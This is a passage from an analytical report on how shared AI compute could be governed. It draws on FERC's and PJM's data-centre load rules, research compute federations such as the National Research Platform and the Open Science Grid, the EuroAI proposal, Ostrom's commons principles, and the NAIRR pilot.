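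The coordinator would struggle most to get exclusive control. A program can reach the processor only through the operating system, but a company can always log in to its own cluster. If the coordinator bought all the machines, it would have no other owners left to coordinate. It could get limited control by contract. Suppose an owner of 1,000 processors hands over 300 of them for ten hours every night and agrees to pay a penalty if it takes them back early. The coordinator would then control 3,000 of the owner's 24,000 processor-hours a day.

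American electricity regulation works within similar limits. PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator, balances supply and demand in 13 states without owning the power plants. Its regulator is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) told PJM and 45 owners of transmission lines to justify or change their rules for large loads (very large electricity users such as data centres). FERC recognised that the line owners may do most of the assessment of new connections, and it did not change that division of rights. Five other owners, including the city of Cleveland's utility, are partly outside FERC's jurisdiction and did not have to respond.

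An operating system receives every request because programs have no other way to make one, whereas an institution receives only the requests people submit to it, and they may submit the same ones elsewhere. If a developer applies to three utilities for one 300-megawatt data centre, planners who add up the applications will count 900 megawatts. FERC was concerned that PJM's rules failed to deter speculative and duplicate requests. Companies and consumer groups had told it that such requests delay other applicants, distort forecasts and can leave existing customers paying for equipment that nobody needs. It asked PJM to consider charging a non-refundable fee, requiring financial commitments that rise as an application advances, and making applicants disclose similar requests pending elsewhere. The Department of Energy went further and urged PJM to track whether each project starts up, shrinks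 or disappears, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026).

A compute coordinator could copy all these rules. It could require users to disclose which other centres they have applied to, and charge those who reserve processors but don't use them. It would still miss private deals between owners and customers unless a law or a membership agreement required both sides to report them.

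The power to interrupt is harder to obtain. A hardware timer lets an operating system take the processor back from any program. In 2026 PJM sought a comparable power over new data centres. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) describes a plan under which they could connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed that PJM could cut them off first when the grid was short. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC thought it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the decision left cutting off data centres largely to the states.

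Contracts are a more dependable way to get the power to interrupt work. Google has agreed with utilities across the country to reduce its electricity demand by up to a gigawatt when needed. People who rent preemptible processors similarly accept interruptions in exchange for a discount. A coordinator that uses such contracts has to buy the power to interrupt that an operating system already has, so it can interrupt only as much work as it has paid for.

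Common units are feasible for electricity. FERC suggested that PJM could define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connects above 69 kilovolts, and doesn't share its connection with a power plant. Equivalent amounts of compute would be harder to define, because output depends on the type of chip and its place in the network. Members of a shared pool could agree on exchange rates between chips, or let prices set them.

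But neither would measure how much the work matters. Bolden wants a scheduler that puts vital national interests ahead of speculative real estate. An operating system can't make that judgement. It only applies priorities that somebody has entered. A public institution has to get its priorities from a legislature or a board and defend them to the people they disadvantage.

A program can't refuse or appeal an operating system's decision, but an institution has to rely on law or voluntary membership, and legal power comes with conditions. FERC, for example, acknowledges that it has only the powers Congress has given it. To replace PJM's rules, it must find them unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. It gave PJM and the line owners 60 days to defend the rules and other parties another 30 days to reply. Voluntary membership needs no statute, but owners will accept the rules only if they get something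 they want in return, such as access to other members' machines when their own are full.

### Users who leave, lobby and misreport

Companies also differ from programs in having outside options. Sivaram (2026) observes in *Data centers can be good citizens* that developers who can't get grid power are already building sites that generate their own. Bolden worries that others will move abroad. In a compute pool, the members with the most to contribute could leave most easily. A hyperscaler with a million chips gains little from sharing with universities, while the universities would lose most of the pool if it left. A coordinator therefore can't leave its largest members much worse off than they would be alone, which limits how much compute it can redistribute to others.

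People can lobby for better rules, too. In January 2026 the governors of PJM's 13 states met a White House energy council and called on PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power supply. They wanted the cost to fall on suppliers of new data centres that had neither arranged their own capacity nor agreed to reduce demand in a shortage. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order for PJM didn't settle who should pay for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). A body that allocated processors could expect similar pressure over its budget shares and fees.

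A coordinator also has to plan around figures that interested parties supply. PJM originally intended to buy 6,800 megawatts in the emergency auction. After utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The revision isn't evidence that anyone lied, since forecasts change for honest reasons. But if PJM had bought the original amount and the low estimate proved right, it would have had more than ten times what it needed.

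The coordinator itself needs supervision. FERC approved only part of PJM's auction plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess", according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). PJM also has an independent market monitor, who filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could reject large loads. FERC denied the complaint and said it was considering the issues in other proceedings, RTO Insider reports. A compute coordinator would need similar checks because its staff could favour the founders' jobs and outsiders would have trouble noticing. At a minimum, it would have to publish who received what, accept an outside auditor and let users appeal its decisions.

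### Is there really a vacuum?

So many public bodies are already involved in PJM's affairs that "vacuum" is a strange description. Federal action on data centres had begun well before Bolden's article. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads. In December FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for loads located beside power plants. It then approved two schemes from Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, in January and June 2026, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) recounts.

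On 18 June it issued orders to all six grid operators under its jurisdiction. In its FERC summary, the commission lists five areas for reform:

- how operators receive and study applications
- who pays for new equipment, and how openly operators report the cost
- what rules apply to loads that share a site with a power plant
- what service to offer large users that can reduce their demand
- how to study power plants built to serve large loads nearby

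Each operator also had 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation. FERC issued separate orders instead of a single national rule because the operators' markets and regions differ.

However, the law firm Foley points out in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* that the orders did not change any tariff (an operator's official rates and terms) or prescribe rules that operators had to adopt. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce them, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

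The grid operators had filed their proposals by mid-November. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. FERC had said that a timely study of a large load takes 60 to 90 days. Thirteen months after the Energy Secretary's directive, much of the reform was still only proposed, and Bolden could fairly cite this as institutional latency. Southwest Power Pool had secured approval for its new rules under the same federal law, which suggests that the delay depends partly on the operator.

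Industry has also begun to organise. On 16 September 2026 Google, Nvidia and the start-up Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, with about 20 members that include Anthropic and the utility National Grid. It revives a largely inactive group from 2014, according to Harder (2026) in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*. The members want faster grid connections for data centres that can reduce their demand when supply is tight by pausing jobs, moving them elsewhere or using batteries. Sivaram, who runs Emerald AI, claims that moderate flexibility when the grid is most strained could make room for 100 gigawatts of data centres without expanding the grid. His company would benefit from that policy. It has completed six demonstrations with Nvidia so far, and a site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia, due to start later in 2026, will be a more demanding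 test.

The Alliance is primarily a lobbying group. Its members share a position on how data centres should use power, but neither Harder nor Sivaram mentions binding duties for members or penalties for ignoring that position. Google's commitment to reduce demand is based on its own agreements with utilities. Sivaram told Harder that data centres should get faster connections only if their reductions are "verifiable and enforceable", which leaves enforcement to utilities and regulators.

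If regulators agree, grid rules will start to affect how operators share processors. A data centre that has to cut its load by a fifth on a hot afternoon must decide whose jobs to pause. The utility has no reason to prefer stopping a university's training run over a start-up's, so the data centre would have to settle the order in its contracts with customers.

This evidence supports Bolden's complaint about fragmented authority better than his claim of a vacuum. Several bodies have overlapping responsibilities for parts of the electricity problem. He is also right that they lack a way to rank projects by public value. Fees and milestones help operators separate serious projects from speculative ones, but an advertising company with a serious project can meet those requirements as easily as a hospital can. FERC's orders leave the siting and construction of data centres to the states and don't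 cover the allocation of the processors inside.

### Nested authority

Bolden's best reply to these objections is that he never proposed a single controller. He would keep local authority and place it within regional and national frameworks that can judge projects across the whole area they affect. For example, a county might decide where a data centre can go and how much noise it can make, while a regional body plans the power lines it needs. This lets people who know local conditions make local decisions.

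Computing also has nested control. A program called a hypervisor can divide one machine among several operating systems, each of which manages its own programs, but the hypervisor can take back anything it has handed out. Sharma and Shah's agents likewise hold only the authority delegated to them from above. American states have a stronger position in regulating retail electricity sales, because Congress reserved that power to them and FERC can't withdraw it if a state uses it badly.

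Disputes therefore arise at the boundaries, and PJM's plan to cut off data centres failed at one of them. PJM has to keep the regional grid running and the states regulate retail service, so both have an interest in a rule about which customers lose power first. The boundary may move again. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC historically avoided claiming jurisdiction over connecting loads, and considers it an open question whether the evidence behind the June orders can sustain them.

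Nesting can also lengthen the delays that Bolden wants to reduce. If a county, a state and a regional body each take six months, a developer waits 18 months if they work one after another, but six if they work at the same time to a common deadline. Bolden calls for the levels to synchronise, but he doesn't propose deadlines or say who would settle disagreements or what happens when one level fails to act. FERC's June orders are more specific on these points. The operators had 60 days to respond and could ask for one extension of up to 90 days, and LaCerte had told them who would decide if they didn't.

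Nested authority is the most defensible part of Bolden's proposal, though he leaves most of the design work undone. It would also suit processors better than a central operating system would. Each owner could run its own scheduler and keep its promises to its users, while a shared body allocated only the hours that owners had pledged. The owners would need to agree in advance on what happens when one of them wants its processors back while someone else's job is running.

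## Federations in which each owner keeps control of its machines

Universities and laboratories have shared processors for decades through federations, in which owners pool their machines under common rules but keep ownership, and no one is in charge of them all. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) compare federations with independent centres, grids and commercial clouds in *FAIR-Compute*, a study of how Britain could share its research computers. They find that federation preserves local control but complicates governance, particularly when one owner's users run up costs on another's machines.

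### Grid computing and PlanetLab

In the late 1990s computer scientists began building grids, which linked computers at many institutions through shared software. In 2001 Ian Foster, Carl Kesselman and Steven Tuecke called the group behind such an arrangement a virtual organisation, meaning a set of people and institutions defined by their rules for sharing. A physics experiment might have members at 40 universities, each of which let all the members use some of its machines. An authority that all the universities recognised issued each researcher a digital certificate, and the experiment confirmed who its members were, so the universities didn't have to vet every visitor. Each university gave members local accounts with whatever limits it chose, and could close the account of anyone who misbehaved.

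The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which handles the data from CERN's particle collider near Geneva, still works as a federation of this kind. Its members pledge capacity, and it compares their machines using a benchmark that runs real physics software and gives results reproducible to better than 1%. Particle physics suits a grid because researchers can analyse each collision separately. Few other fields adopted grids as readily. Zachariadis and colleagues list the complexity of the software that links the machines among the model's weaknesses.

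To join PlanetLab, which ran from 2002 to 2020, a university had to host at least two machines. Its researchers could then use small parts of machines at hundreds of other sites. Owners didn't know most of these users, but they trusted PlanetLab's central operators, who vouched for the researchers and managed the software remotely. The network was good for testing internet services, which need many locations but little processing at each. Heavy computation ran poorly because many users shared each machine, and demand rose before conference deadlines.

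### Joining the National Research Platform

The National Research Platform is the closest American equivalent for AI. A team led from the University of California, San Diego, runs it, largely with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). *The National Research Platform* (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a single Kubernetes cluster spanning more than 70 sites. In spring 2025 it had over 1,400 GPUs, from old gaming cards to Nvidia's H200. By 2026 it had 82 member institutions and 1,465 GPUs, according to CENIC, which runs California's research and education network. Even if every GPU matched an H100, the Platform would have less than 0.1% of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025.

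A site can join in three ways:

- It gives the Platform's staff remote control of the hardware, and they install and update everything from the firmware upwards.
- It installs the Ubuntu operating system itself, and the staff then add the cluster software and maintain the machine.
- It links a Kubernetes cluster that it already runs, and the two clusters pass jobs to each other.

The third option leaves the site fully in charge of its own machines, but most members have chosen to give up more control. Würthwein (2024), in *Towards a Globally Distributed Open Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 68 institutions in the Platform, 43 of which had joined at the hardware level. These 43 have handed over the daily running of their machines but keep legal ownership, some priority and the right to leave.

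Owners accept this because administration is expensive. According to a National Research Platform overview from about 2022, a researcher can buy an eight-GPU machine with a grant but usually can't afford to pay somebody to run it. The Platform's staff use automated tools to update hundreds of machines at once, so each new one adds little work. The campus supplies power, cooling, a network connection and somebody to replace broken parts. Over a machine's life, power and networking cost more than the hardware, so the campus still contributes substantially.

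Some owners are also obliged to share. Certain NSF grants for campus computing require the recipient to make 20% of the equipment available to outsiders, and joining the Platform satisfies that condition.

### How owners keep priority

Machines donated to the National Research Platform (NRP) normally serve all users. An owner who temporarily wants them back fills in a form, and the NRP's administrators can reserve them for the owner's group. According to the NRP's training page *The NRP User Portal*, administrators also reserve machines for events such as hackathons, but not for users who only have a deadline to meet. Once administrators mark a machine as reserved, the scheduler keeps everyone else's jobs off it.

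The Platform has also been testing a scheduler called YuniKorn, which guarantees each research group a certain amount of processing. A group below its guarantee can preempt jobs from groups above theirs. Suppose the cluster is full, a university with a guarantee of 32 GPUs is using 20, and another group with a guarantee of 8 is using 30. The university can take back up to 12 GPUs from the other group, leaving it with at least 18. The National Research Platform's *Yunikorn scheduler* page describes a plan to set each university's guarantee automatically to match the equipment it hosts, but this work was unfinished. The page also calls the preemption rules "strong suggestions, not guarantees".

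A university's priority depends partly on software settings and partly on administrators it does not employ. *GPUnion* (2025) describes a system for sharing GPUs on one campus that gives owners much firmer control. A kill switch lets them reclaim a GPU instantly, and the software then tries to recover the interrupted work. This makes lending safer for owners but exposes borrowers to a greater risk of interruption.

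Platform members can also withdraw altogether. CENIC (2024) tells Californian campuses in a guide that participation is voluntary and that owners can recall equipment at will. When they do, Kubernetes restarts the affected jobs on other machines if there is room.

### Keeping users apart

Researchers log in with their university accounts and work in a namespace, an area of the cluster set aside for their research group. They can't start, stop or inspect jobs in another group's namespace. University and laboratory administrators can add members and create projects without asking the central team.

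This separation isn't strong enough for confidential data. The National Research Platform's draft *Acceptable Use Policy* bars health records, student records and any other data protected by law or a data-use agreement. The government agency with hospital records in the earlier example would therefore have to use a different system, even if the platform had enough free GPUs.

Weitzel and colleagues report that intruders have also mined cryptocurrency on badly secured notebook servers that researchers had set up themselves. The staff first looked for overloaded machines, but many of those were doing legitimate research. The staff now use software that records which programs are running in each namespace and flags suspicious ones.

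### How much of the Platform people use

In 2024 the Platform's users consumed 5 million GPU-hours. Individual researchers at 50 campuses, including community colleges, accounted for more than three quarters of this. In the twelve months ending in spring 2025, use reached 6.6 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 750 GPUs running continuously.

According to CENIC, an average of 800 GPUs were in use each day in 2025, which left more than 600 free. That average includes every GPU that somebody had requested, even if it was idle. Weitzel and colleagues report much lower average GPU utilisation, which rose from 21% to 31% after the Platform introduced a reservation system for its A100s, among its most powerful GPUs. They don't define utilisation, but it presumably measures how busy the chips are. The reservation system probably helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes,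 such as growing demand.

The Platform has to ration some GPUs even though 600 are free every day. According to CENIC's 2024 guide, capacity was comfortable except for A100s and H100s, which researchers were competing for. Pooling has given many people access to modest GPUs that would otherwise sit idle, but it has done less for those who need the best ones, because few owners have any to spare.

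### The Open Science Grid

The Open Science Grid (OSG) requires less of its members than the Platform does. It links whole clusters, each of which keeps its own scheduler, whereas the Platform combines individual machines under a single scheduler. According to OSG's *Campus Cyberinfrastructure* page, the consortium owns no processors and provides only software and support.

OSG runs work at a site through a few user accounts on the local system. Its software uses those accounts to submit pilot jobs, which wait in the local queue like any other job. When a pilot job starts, it fetches research tasks from outside the site and runs them until its time is up. The site can limit these accounts or give its own researchers priority over them, so it keeps complete control over allocation, as OSG promises, and no outsider has to administer its machines.

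This lighter commitment has attracted more members. Würthwein counted 143 institutions that had joined through their existing batch or storage systems, about twice as many as had joined the Platform. The Platform also contributes to OSG by running OSG jobs at low priority on processors that would otherwise sit idle, which provided 6.5 million CPU-hours in 2024.

Owners' control over their machines tightly limits what users can run. Each job in the Open Science Pool, OSG's shared pool of processors, must fit on one machine. ACCESS, the American programme for national research computers, warns users that the site running a job can interrupt it at any time. OSG's *Computation on the Open Science Pool* describes the ideal job as one that uses a single CPU core for less than ten hours, with thousands like it running at once. Jobs that need over 20 hours are a poor fit unless they save checkpoints.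 Almost no training run for a large model fits these limits.

### Ostrom's principles applied to compute

Federations with no central authority face a problem that economists have studied in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. If everyone can draw on a shared resource, each user has a reason to take too much and contribute too little. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found communities that had avoided this for centuries without privatising the resource or handing it to the state. She identified eight principles that the successful ones tended to follow. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to data, compute and other ingredients of AI. The paper doesn't assess the National Research Platform, but enough of the platform's rules are public to compare them with Ostrom's principles.

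| Ostrom's principle | Practice on the Platform |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Staff keep an inventory of machines, and access is free to non-profit educational institutions |
| Contributions in line with benefits and local conditions | Groups that donate hardware get a larger allowance, and others use what is available |
| Collective choice, so that users can help change the rules | Partners meet at workshops and talk in online channels, but the central team runs the cluster |
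| Monitoring by people accountable to users | Dashboards show usage, and a public page lists jobs that waste resources |
| Graduated sanctions, which grow with the offence | Users face warnings, limits, deletion of old workloads and finally bans |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle conflicts | Administrators answer forms and chat messages |
| Freedom to organise without outside interference | The federal government funds the Platform, and members can leave |
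| Nested layers of organisation | Universities contain laboratories, which contain projects |

The National Research Platform does well on monitoring and sanctions. Under its *Cluster Policies*, users should keep each GPU they request more than 40% busy, and nobody may run more than four jobs that fall below this threshold or similar ones for CPUs and memory. Staff delete long-running services, normally after two weeks, but send the owners three notices first. Anyone who runs a job that merely sleeps, to hold on to processors, faces a ban. Researchers at the Allen Institute used a similar trick until its new scheduler discouraged it. Garrido-Merchán judges graduated sanctions to be among the least developed parts of shared AI institutions generally, so the Platform looks better than most here.

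These sanctions apply to users rather than owners. A university that unplugs its machines during somebody's experiment hasn't broken any rule. The central team can deny it the larger allowance, but has no other obvious way to discourage such withdrawals.

The Platform is weaker on collective choice. Owners can raise complaints at events such as the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Seventh National Research Platform (7NRP) Workshop*, which was due to bring together more than 100 representatives of partners and other institutions in May 2026. But this doesn't give them a vote, and the administrators decide who gets a reservation. Garrido-Merchán similarly criticises the National AI Research Resource, the federal programme for sharing compute, because officials set its eligibility and allocation rules. A member that dislikes the Platform's rules may find it easier to leave than to change them.

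Ostrom's theory also fits compute imperfectly. The fishermen she studied couldn't easily keep others off the water, and overfishing one year left fewer fish for the next. GPU owners can lock people out with a password, as Garrido-Merchán acknowledges, and heavy use today doesn't reduce the GPU-hours available tomorrow. Unused hours can't be saved for later. A university that leaves a federation also takes its processors with it, whereas a fisherman who quits leaves the fish behind. Overuse is therefore a smaller danger to a compute federation than owners who never contribute or who leave when demand rises.

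### The EuroAI proposal

In 2026 a proposal called *Federated Compute for Europe (EuroAI)* appeared on Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion site. It describes long queues at some European centres and unused capacity at others, but gives no figures. It attributes this mismatch to funders judging centres by the money and projects they attract, not by how fully they use their machines. It argues that "any approach that depends on goodwill will fail" under those incentives.

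Centres can share spare capacity through a small common interface rather than a new platform. Each centre decides how much to offer and on what conditions, and can withdraw its offer at any time. It publishes the amount through the interface, and software matches waiting jobs to it. A job's place in the queue depends on how long it has waited, what type of work it is, and how much its home centre has contributed compared with what that centre has used. Centres agree on these rules once instead of negotiating over every job. Two or three centres could begin with a limited set of batch jobs, which run without a user present.

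According to the proposal, the scheme can't help when every centre is full or when a job depends on data that can't move.

Public comments on the proposal in April 2026 were favourable. One reader, Daniel Živica, welcomed the shift from relying on goodwill to using incentives and agreed that divided governance was a bigger obstacle than hardware. But the proposal has several weaknesses.

One weakness of the proposal is that a centre may be unable to use its credit when it needs to. Suppose centre B lends centre A 200 GPUs for 12 hours every night. After 30 nights, B has earned 72,000 GPU-hours of credit. If A is always full, it can't repay B directly, and other centres can't either if they are busy in the same months as B. A payment system would let B use its earnings elsewhere, but the proposal avoids one. The proposal also postpones deciding how to compare different machines, for which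 the physics grid needed a carefully designed benchmark.

Jobs could also pile up in the wrong place. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a federation that sent jobs between research computers, and found that it could minimise average delay while concentrating load on the receiving centre, where local users may then wait longer. They compare this to road traffic, in which each driver picks the fastest route and the whole network can slow down. EuroAI partly guards against this by letting each centre cap what it offers, but a cautious centre will set a low cap, which leaves less to share.

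The proposal is weakest on disputes. Centres would handle conflicts themselves under agreed rules, with no outside arbitration at first. Two centres that trust each other could settle a conflict informally, but twenty would need somebody to decide whether a centre had exaggerated its contribution or withdrawn capacity unfairly. That role would begin to resemble the central authority that the proposal says is unnecessary. EuroAI's matching rule addresses the more technical part of the problem, but in a small survey by Zachariadis and colleagues, ten people who mostly ran or funded British research computing thought that the obstacles to federation were as much organisational as technical.

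### Why spare capacity rarely suits large training runs

Interruptions become much more serious as a job uses more machines. Suppose owners reclaim each lent machine at random, once every 100 hours on average. A ten-hour job on one machine has a 90% chance of finishing without interruption. A job that needs 50 machines at once would lose one every two hours on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of running for ten hours without interruption. If it saved a checkpoint every hour, it would still waste nearly a quarter of its processor time, even if it could replace each lost machine immediately. Real interruptions are harder to handle than these random ones, because many owners want their machines back in the same busy week.

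Spreading a training run across distant sites slows it further. In its guide, CENIC asks sites to connect their computing machines at 10 gigabits a second. A model with 7 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Sending one full set of updates over such a connection therefore takes at least 11 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a whole training step in Fluidstack's best placement. Federated learning reduces the traffic by letting each site train on its own data and combining the results only occasionally. It is useful for hospitals that can't share records, but it changes how the model learns and can't simply replace a conventional training run.

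Inference is a better use of scattered machines because separate requests don't have to wait for each other. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) work for a blockchain company that promotes distributed computing, but even they limit their case in *DICOMPUTE* to work that divides easily and either tolerates delay or needs to stay near its data. They expect central clusters to keep their advantage for large, tightly connected jobs, and they exclude training large models from their argument.

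Shared GPUs also suit small research projects. CENIC describes a professor at California State University, Northridge, who used 13,000 GPU-hours in 2025 to develop a model that removes noise from images, never using more than five GPUs at once. A biologist at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo needed 253 GPU-hours to study reptile genomes. Neither had to win a grant for computing time. CENIC chose these examples to promote the service, but they show that a few borrowed GPUs can support research at a university with little equipment of its own.

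The owners who supply those GPUs need something in return. The best argument for joining is that members can buy for their average needs and borrow for their peaks. Two universities might each need 40 GPUs in most weeks and 100 in their busiest. Without sharing, they would have to buy 200 in total. With sharing, 140 are enough if their busy weeks never coincide. If those weeks do coincide, for example because both universities are preparing papers for the same conference, they still need 200 and sharing doesn't reduce the number they have to buy.

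A related weakness is that the Platform's incentive to contribute is guaranteed access, which adds little while hundreds of GPUs are free for anyone to use. The guarantee becomes valuable when the cluster fills up, but that is also when owners give up the most by lending their machines. CENIC's guide warns that researchers from institutions that contribute nothing may at that point have to run their work in the background or apply to federal agencies for time.

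For now, the most dependable benefit to owners is probably free administration, and the NSF pays for most of it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center expected that funding to last until 2033. If it ended sooner, the owners would still have their machines but would have to pay people to run them.

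## National research compute in the United States and Britain

Federations depend on owners who choose to lend their machines. A government can instead pay for research compute and give it away, but it then needs a way to choose among applicants. In the United States, the NSF leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. Britain has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), built around two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge.

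The economic case is much the same in both countries. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) argues that universities produce public goods, such as scientific knowledge that anyone can use. Because universities capture little of the financial return, they can't afford to compete with companies for chips.

### From proposal to running job

The university in the earlier example, which wanted 1,000 processors for a week to train a climate model, could apply to NAIRR. Maytal Dahan of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, who works on the pilot's web portal, describes the requirements in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026). The project must involve AI, and everyone on the team must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States. Only a few machines are restricted to citizens. The team must use its allocation within 12 months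 and make the results openly available.

The start-up in the example would find this harder. An early version of the call, reproduced in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, admitted start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Dahan says only that commercial organisations "may be eligible". A company that plans to sell its model may also dislike the rule on open results.

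Applicants can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time. The university would explain its scientific goal, the team's experience and the support it needs, and show how it arrived at 168,000 GPU-hours. Reviewers expect that estimate to come from tests. A team with no machine to run tests on can first request a start-up allocation, which takes two weeks to review and provides one machine for up to three months.

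At least two reviewers read each full proposal, and the number depends on the size and complexity of the request. They consider whether the project fits the pilot's priorities, which include scientific discovery, AI security and open-source tools. They also consider whether the method is feasible, whether the team could start immediately and whether it needs the pilot's resources.

A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines. It may reduce a request. If the best machine is full, it moves a worthwhile project to another one as far as availability permits, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. None of the federal machines on Dahan's list has 1,000 GPUs of the H100's generation. The largest, Vista in Texas, has 608, so the climate model would occupy all of Vista for eleven and a half days. The committee would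 more likely offer about 100 GPUs for ten weeks.

Companies that donate resources also sit on this committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from those companies, and a researcher testing a company's model for security flaws might well do so.

Each award uses the provider's own units, which may be GPU-hours, dollars of cloud credit or tokens (the pieces of text that language models process). Dahan gives the example of a class of 150 students who each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. The Jetstream2 cloud at Indiana University charges 32 units an hour for a suitable machine, so the instructor would request 96,000 units.

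The provider takes one to three weeks to set up accounts, and then the team can submit jobs. NAIRR decides who may use a machine and how much they may use over the year, but the machine's scheduler determines when each job starts.

### Federal machines and company donations

The NAIRR pilot started quickly because most of its federal machines already existed. Dahan lists five university systems that together have 1,360 H100-generation GPUs and many older ones. The NSF's ACCESS programme also allocates time on some of these machines.

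Companies and non-profits had contributed about $100 million in goods and services to the NAIRR pilot by early 2026, according to *Pushing the boundaries of AI development* (Dempsey, 2026). Dempsey is a research director at Red Hat, a software company that takes part in the pilot. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the neocloud Voltage Park promised a million hours on H100 GPUs, enough to run 114 of them for a year. Anthropic and OpenAI offer access to their models, and some companies also work directly with selected research teams.

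At the top rate Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for compute, $100 million would last about two and a half days.

Companies can also stop contributing resources. In January 2026 Dahan listed the clouds of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "On Pause", which left Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM with its partners. She doesn't give a reason, but the companies may have used up what they had pledged, since the early call warned that resources could leave the pilot for that reason. Researchers who had planned projects around those clouds had to look elsewhere.

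Moving a project to another provider can be difficult. Dempsey explains that much open-source AI software was written for Kubernetes clusters in commercial clouds, while national laboratories had built supercomputers that work differently. The pilot therefore produced several kinds of system instead of one central design. She thinks this was beneficial, although it made coordination much harder.

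### Sensitive data

NAIRR Secure is a separate branch for sensitive data, such as the government agency's hospital records in the example. NSF put the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health jointly in charge of it.

The Department of Energy had planned to retire Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, at the end of 2023. It instead kept Summit running until October 2024 to support NAIRR Secure, and researchers could use Oak Ridge's CITADEL framework for protected data, according to insideHPC's *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024). By January 2026, Dahan's list of federal resources included one specialised secure environment, intended for statistical analysis of federal data.

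Applicants must declare restricted material, such as health records and export-controlled code, so the committee can rule out unsuitable machines. Dempsey reports substantial progress on secure infrastructure but says the safe exchange of data between providers is still an unsolved problem. The agency would have somewhere to apply, but it would probably have far fewer machines to choose from than the university.

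### Awards and demand

The pilot served more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* puts the total since 2024 at more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. By September 2026, the pilot had reached about 900 teams and educators.

These figures cover only awards, so they are weak evidence about demand. They don't show how many researchers the pilot turned away or how far the committee cut the requests it approved.

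CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that the early pilot's computing capacity equalled roughly 5,000 H100s, and Nagar and Eaves reached the same figure. That is about 0.3% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. CSET also estimated that all the compute allocated to projects came to 3.2 × 10^24 operations. This would probably have been enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, once, but it would not have been enough to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

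The average award is therefore small. Nine hundred awards in two and a half years is 360 a year. If 360 teams shared 5,000 H100s equally, each would have about 14. With 14 GPUs, a team can adapt an existing model or study how it works, but can't train a large one from scratch. Nagar and Eaves conclude that the programme is probably too small for the American research community.

### The operations centre

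In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Frank Würthwein, who also heads the San Diego centre, directs the project, and Dahan is one of his deputies. The operations centre will build a single national portal, support and train users, coordinate providers and gradually take over work from the pilot's teams. NSF also expects it to coordinate with new state and regional computing hubs.

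The NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), gives the centre narrow powers. The award doesn't pay for the centre to buy or run the machines that researchers use, or for competitions to select and fund the resources that join NAIRR. An NSF office supervises the centre and agrees its milestones.

The centre doesn't control allocation at first either. The pilot's existing teams continue to manage proposals and reviews while the centre prepares a plan for that work, due after 12 months. The centre should complete any handover by month 24, when the NSF will review its performance. The NSF can renew the award for another five years if it is satisfied and has the money.

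The centre must consult providers regularly, but its duties give it no obvious way to compel them. It couldn't order Amazon to resume its contribution or make a university put NAIRR's jobs ahead of its own. It can at least appeal to the NSF about universities, since the NSF funds many of their machines. Companies give voluntarily, so the centre has to persuade them that the publicity, research or contact with future customers is worth the cost.

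Users will have a forum with an elected chair and board, independent of the centre. They can use it to report problems and suggest improvements, which gives them a more formal voice than members of the National Research Platform have. But the forum only advises and has no vote on who receives compute.

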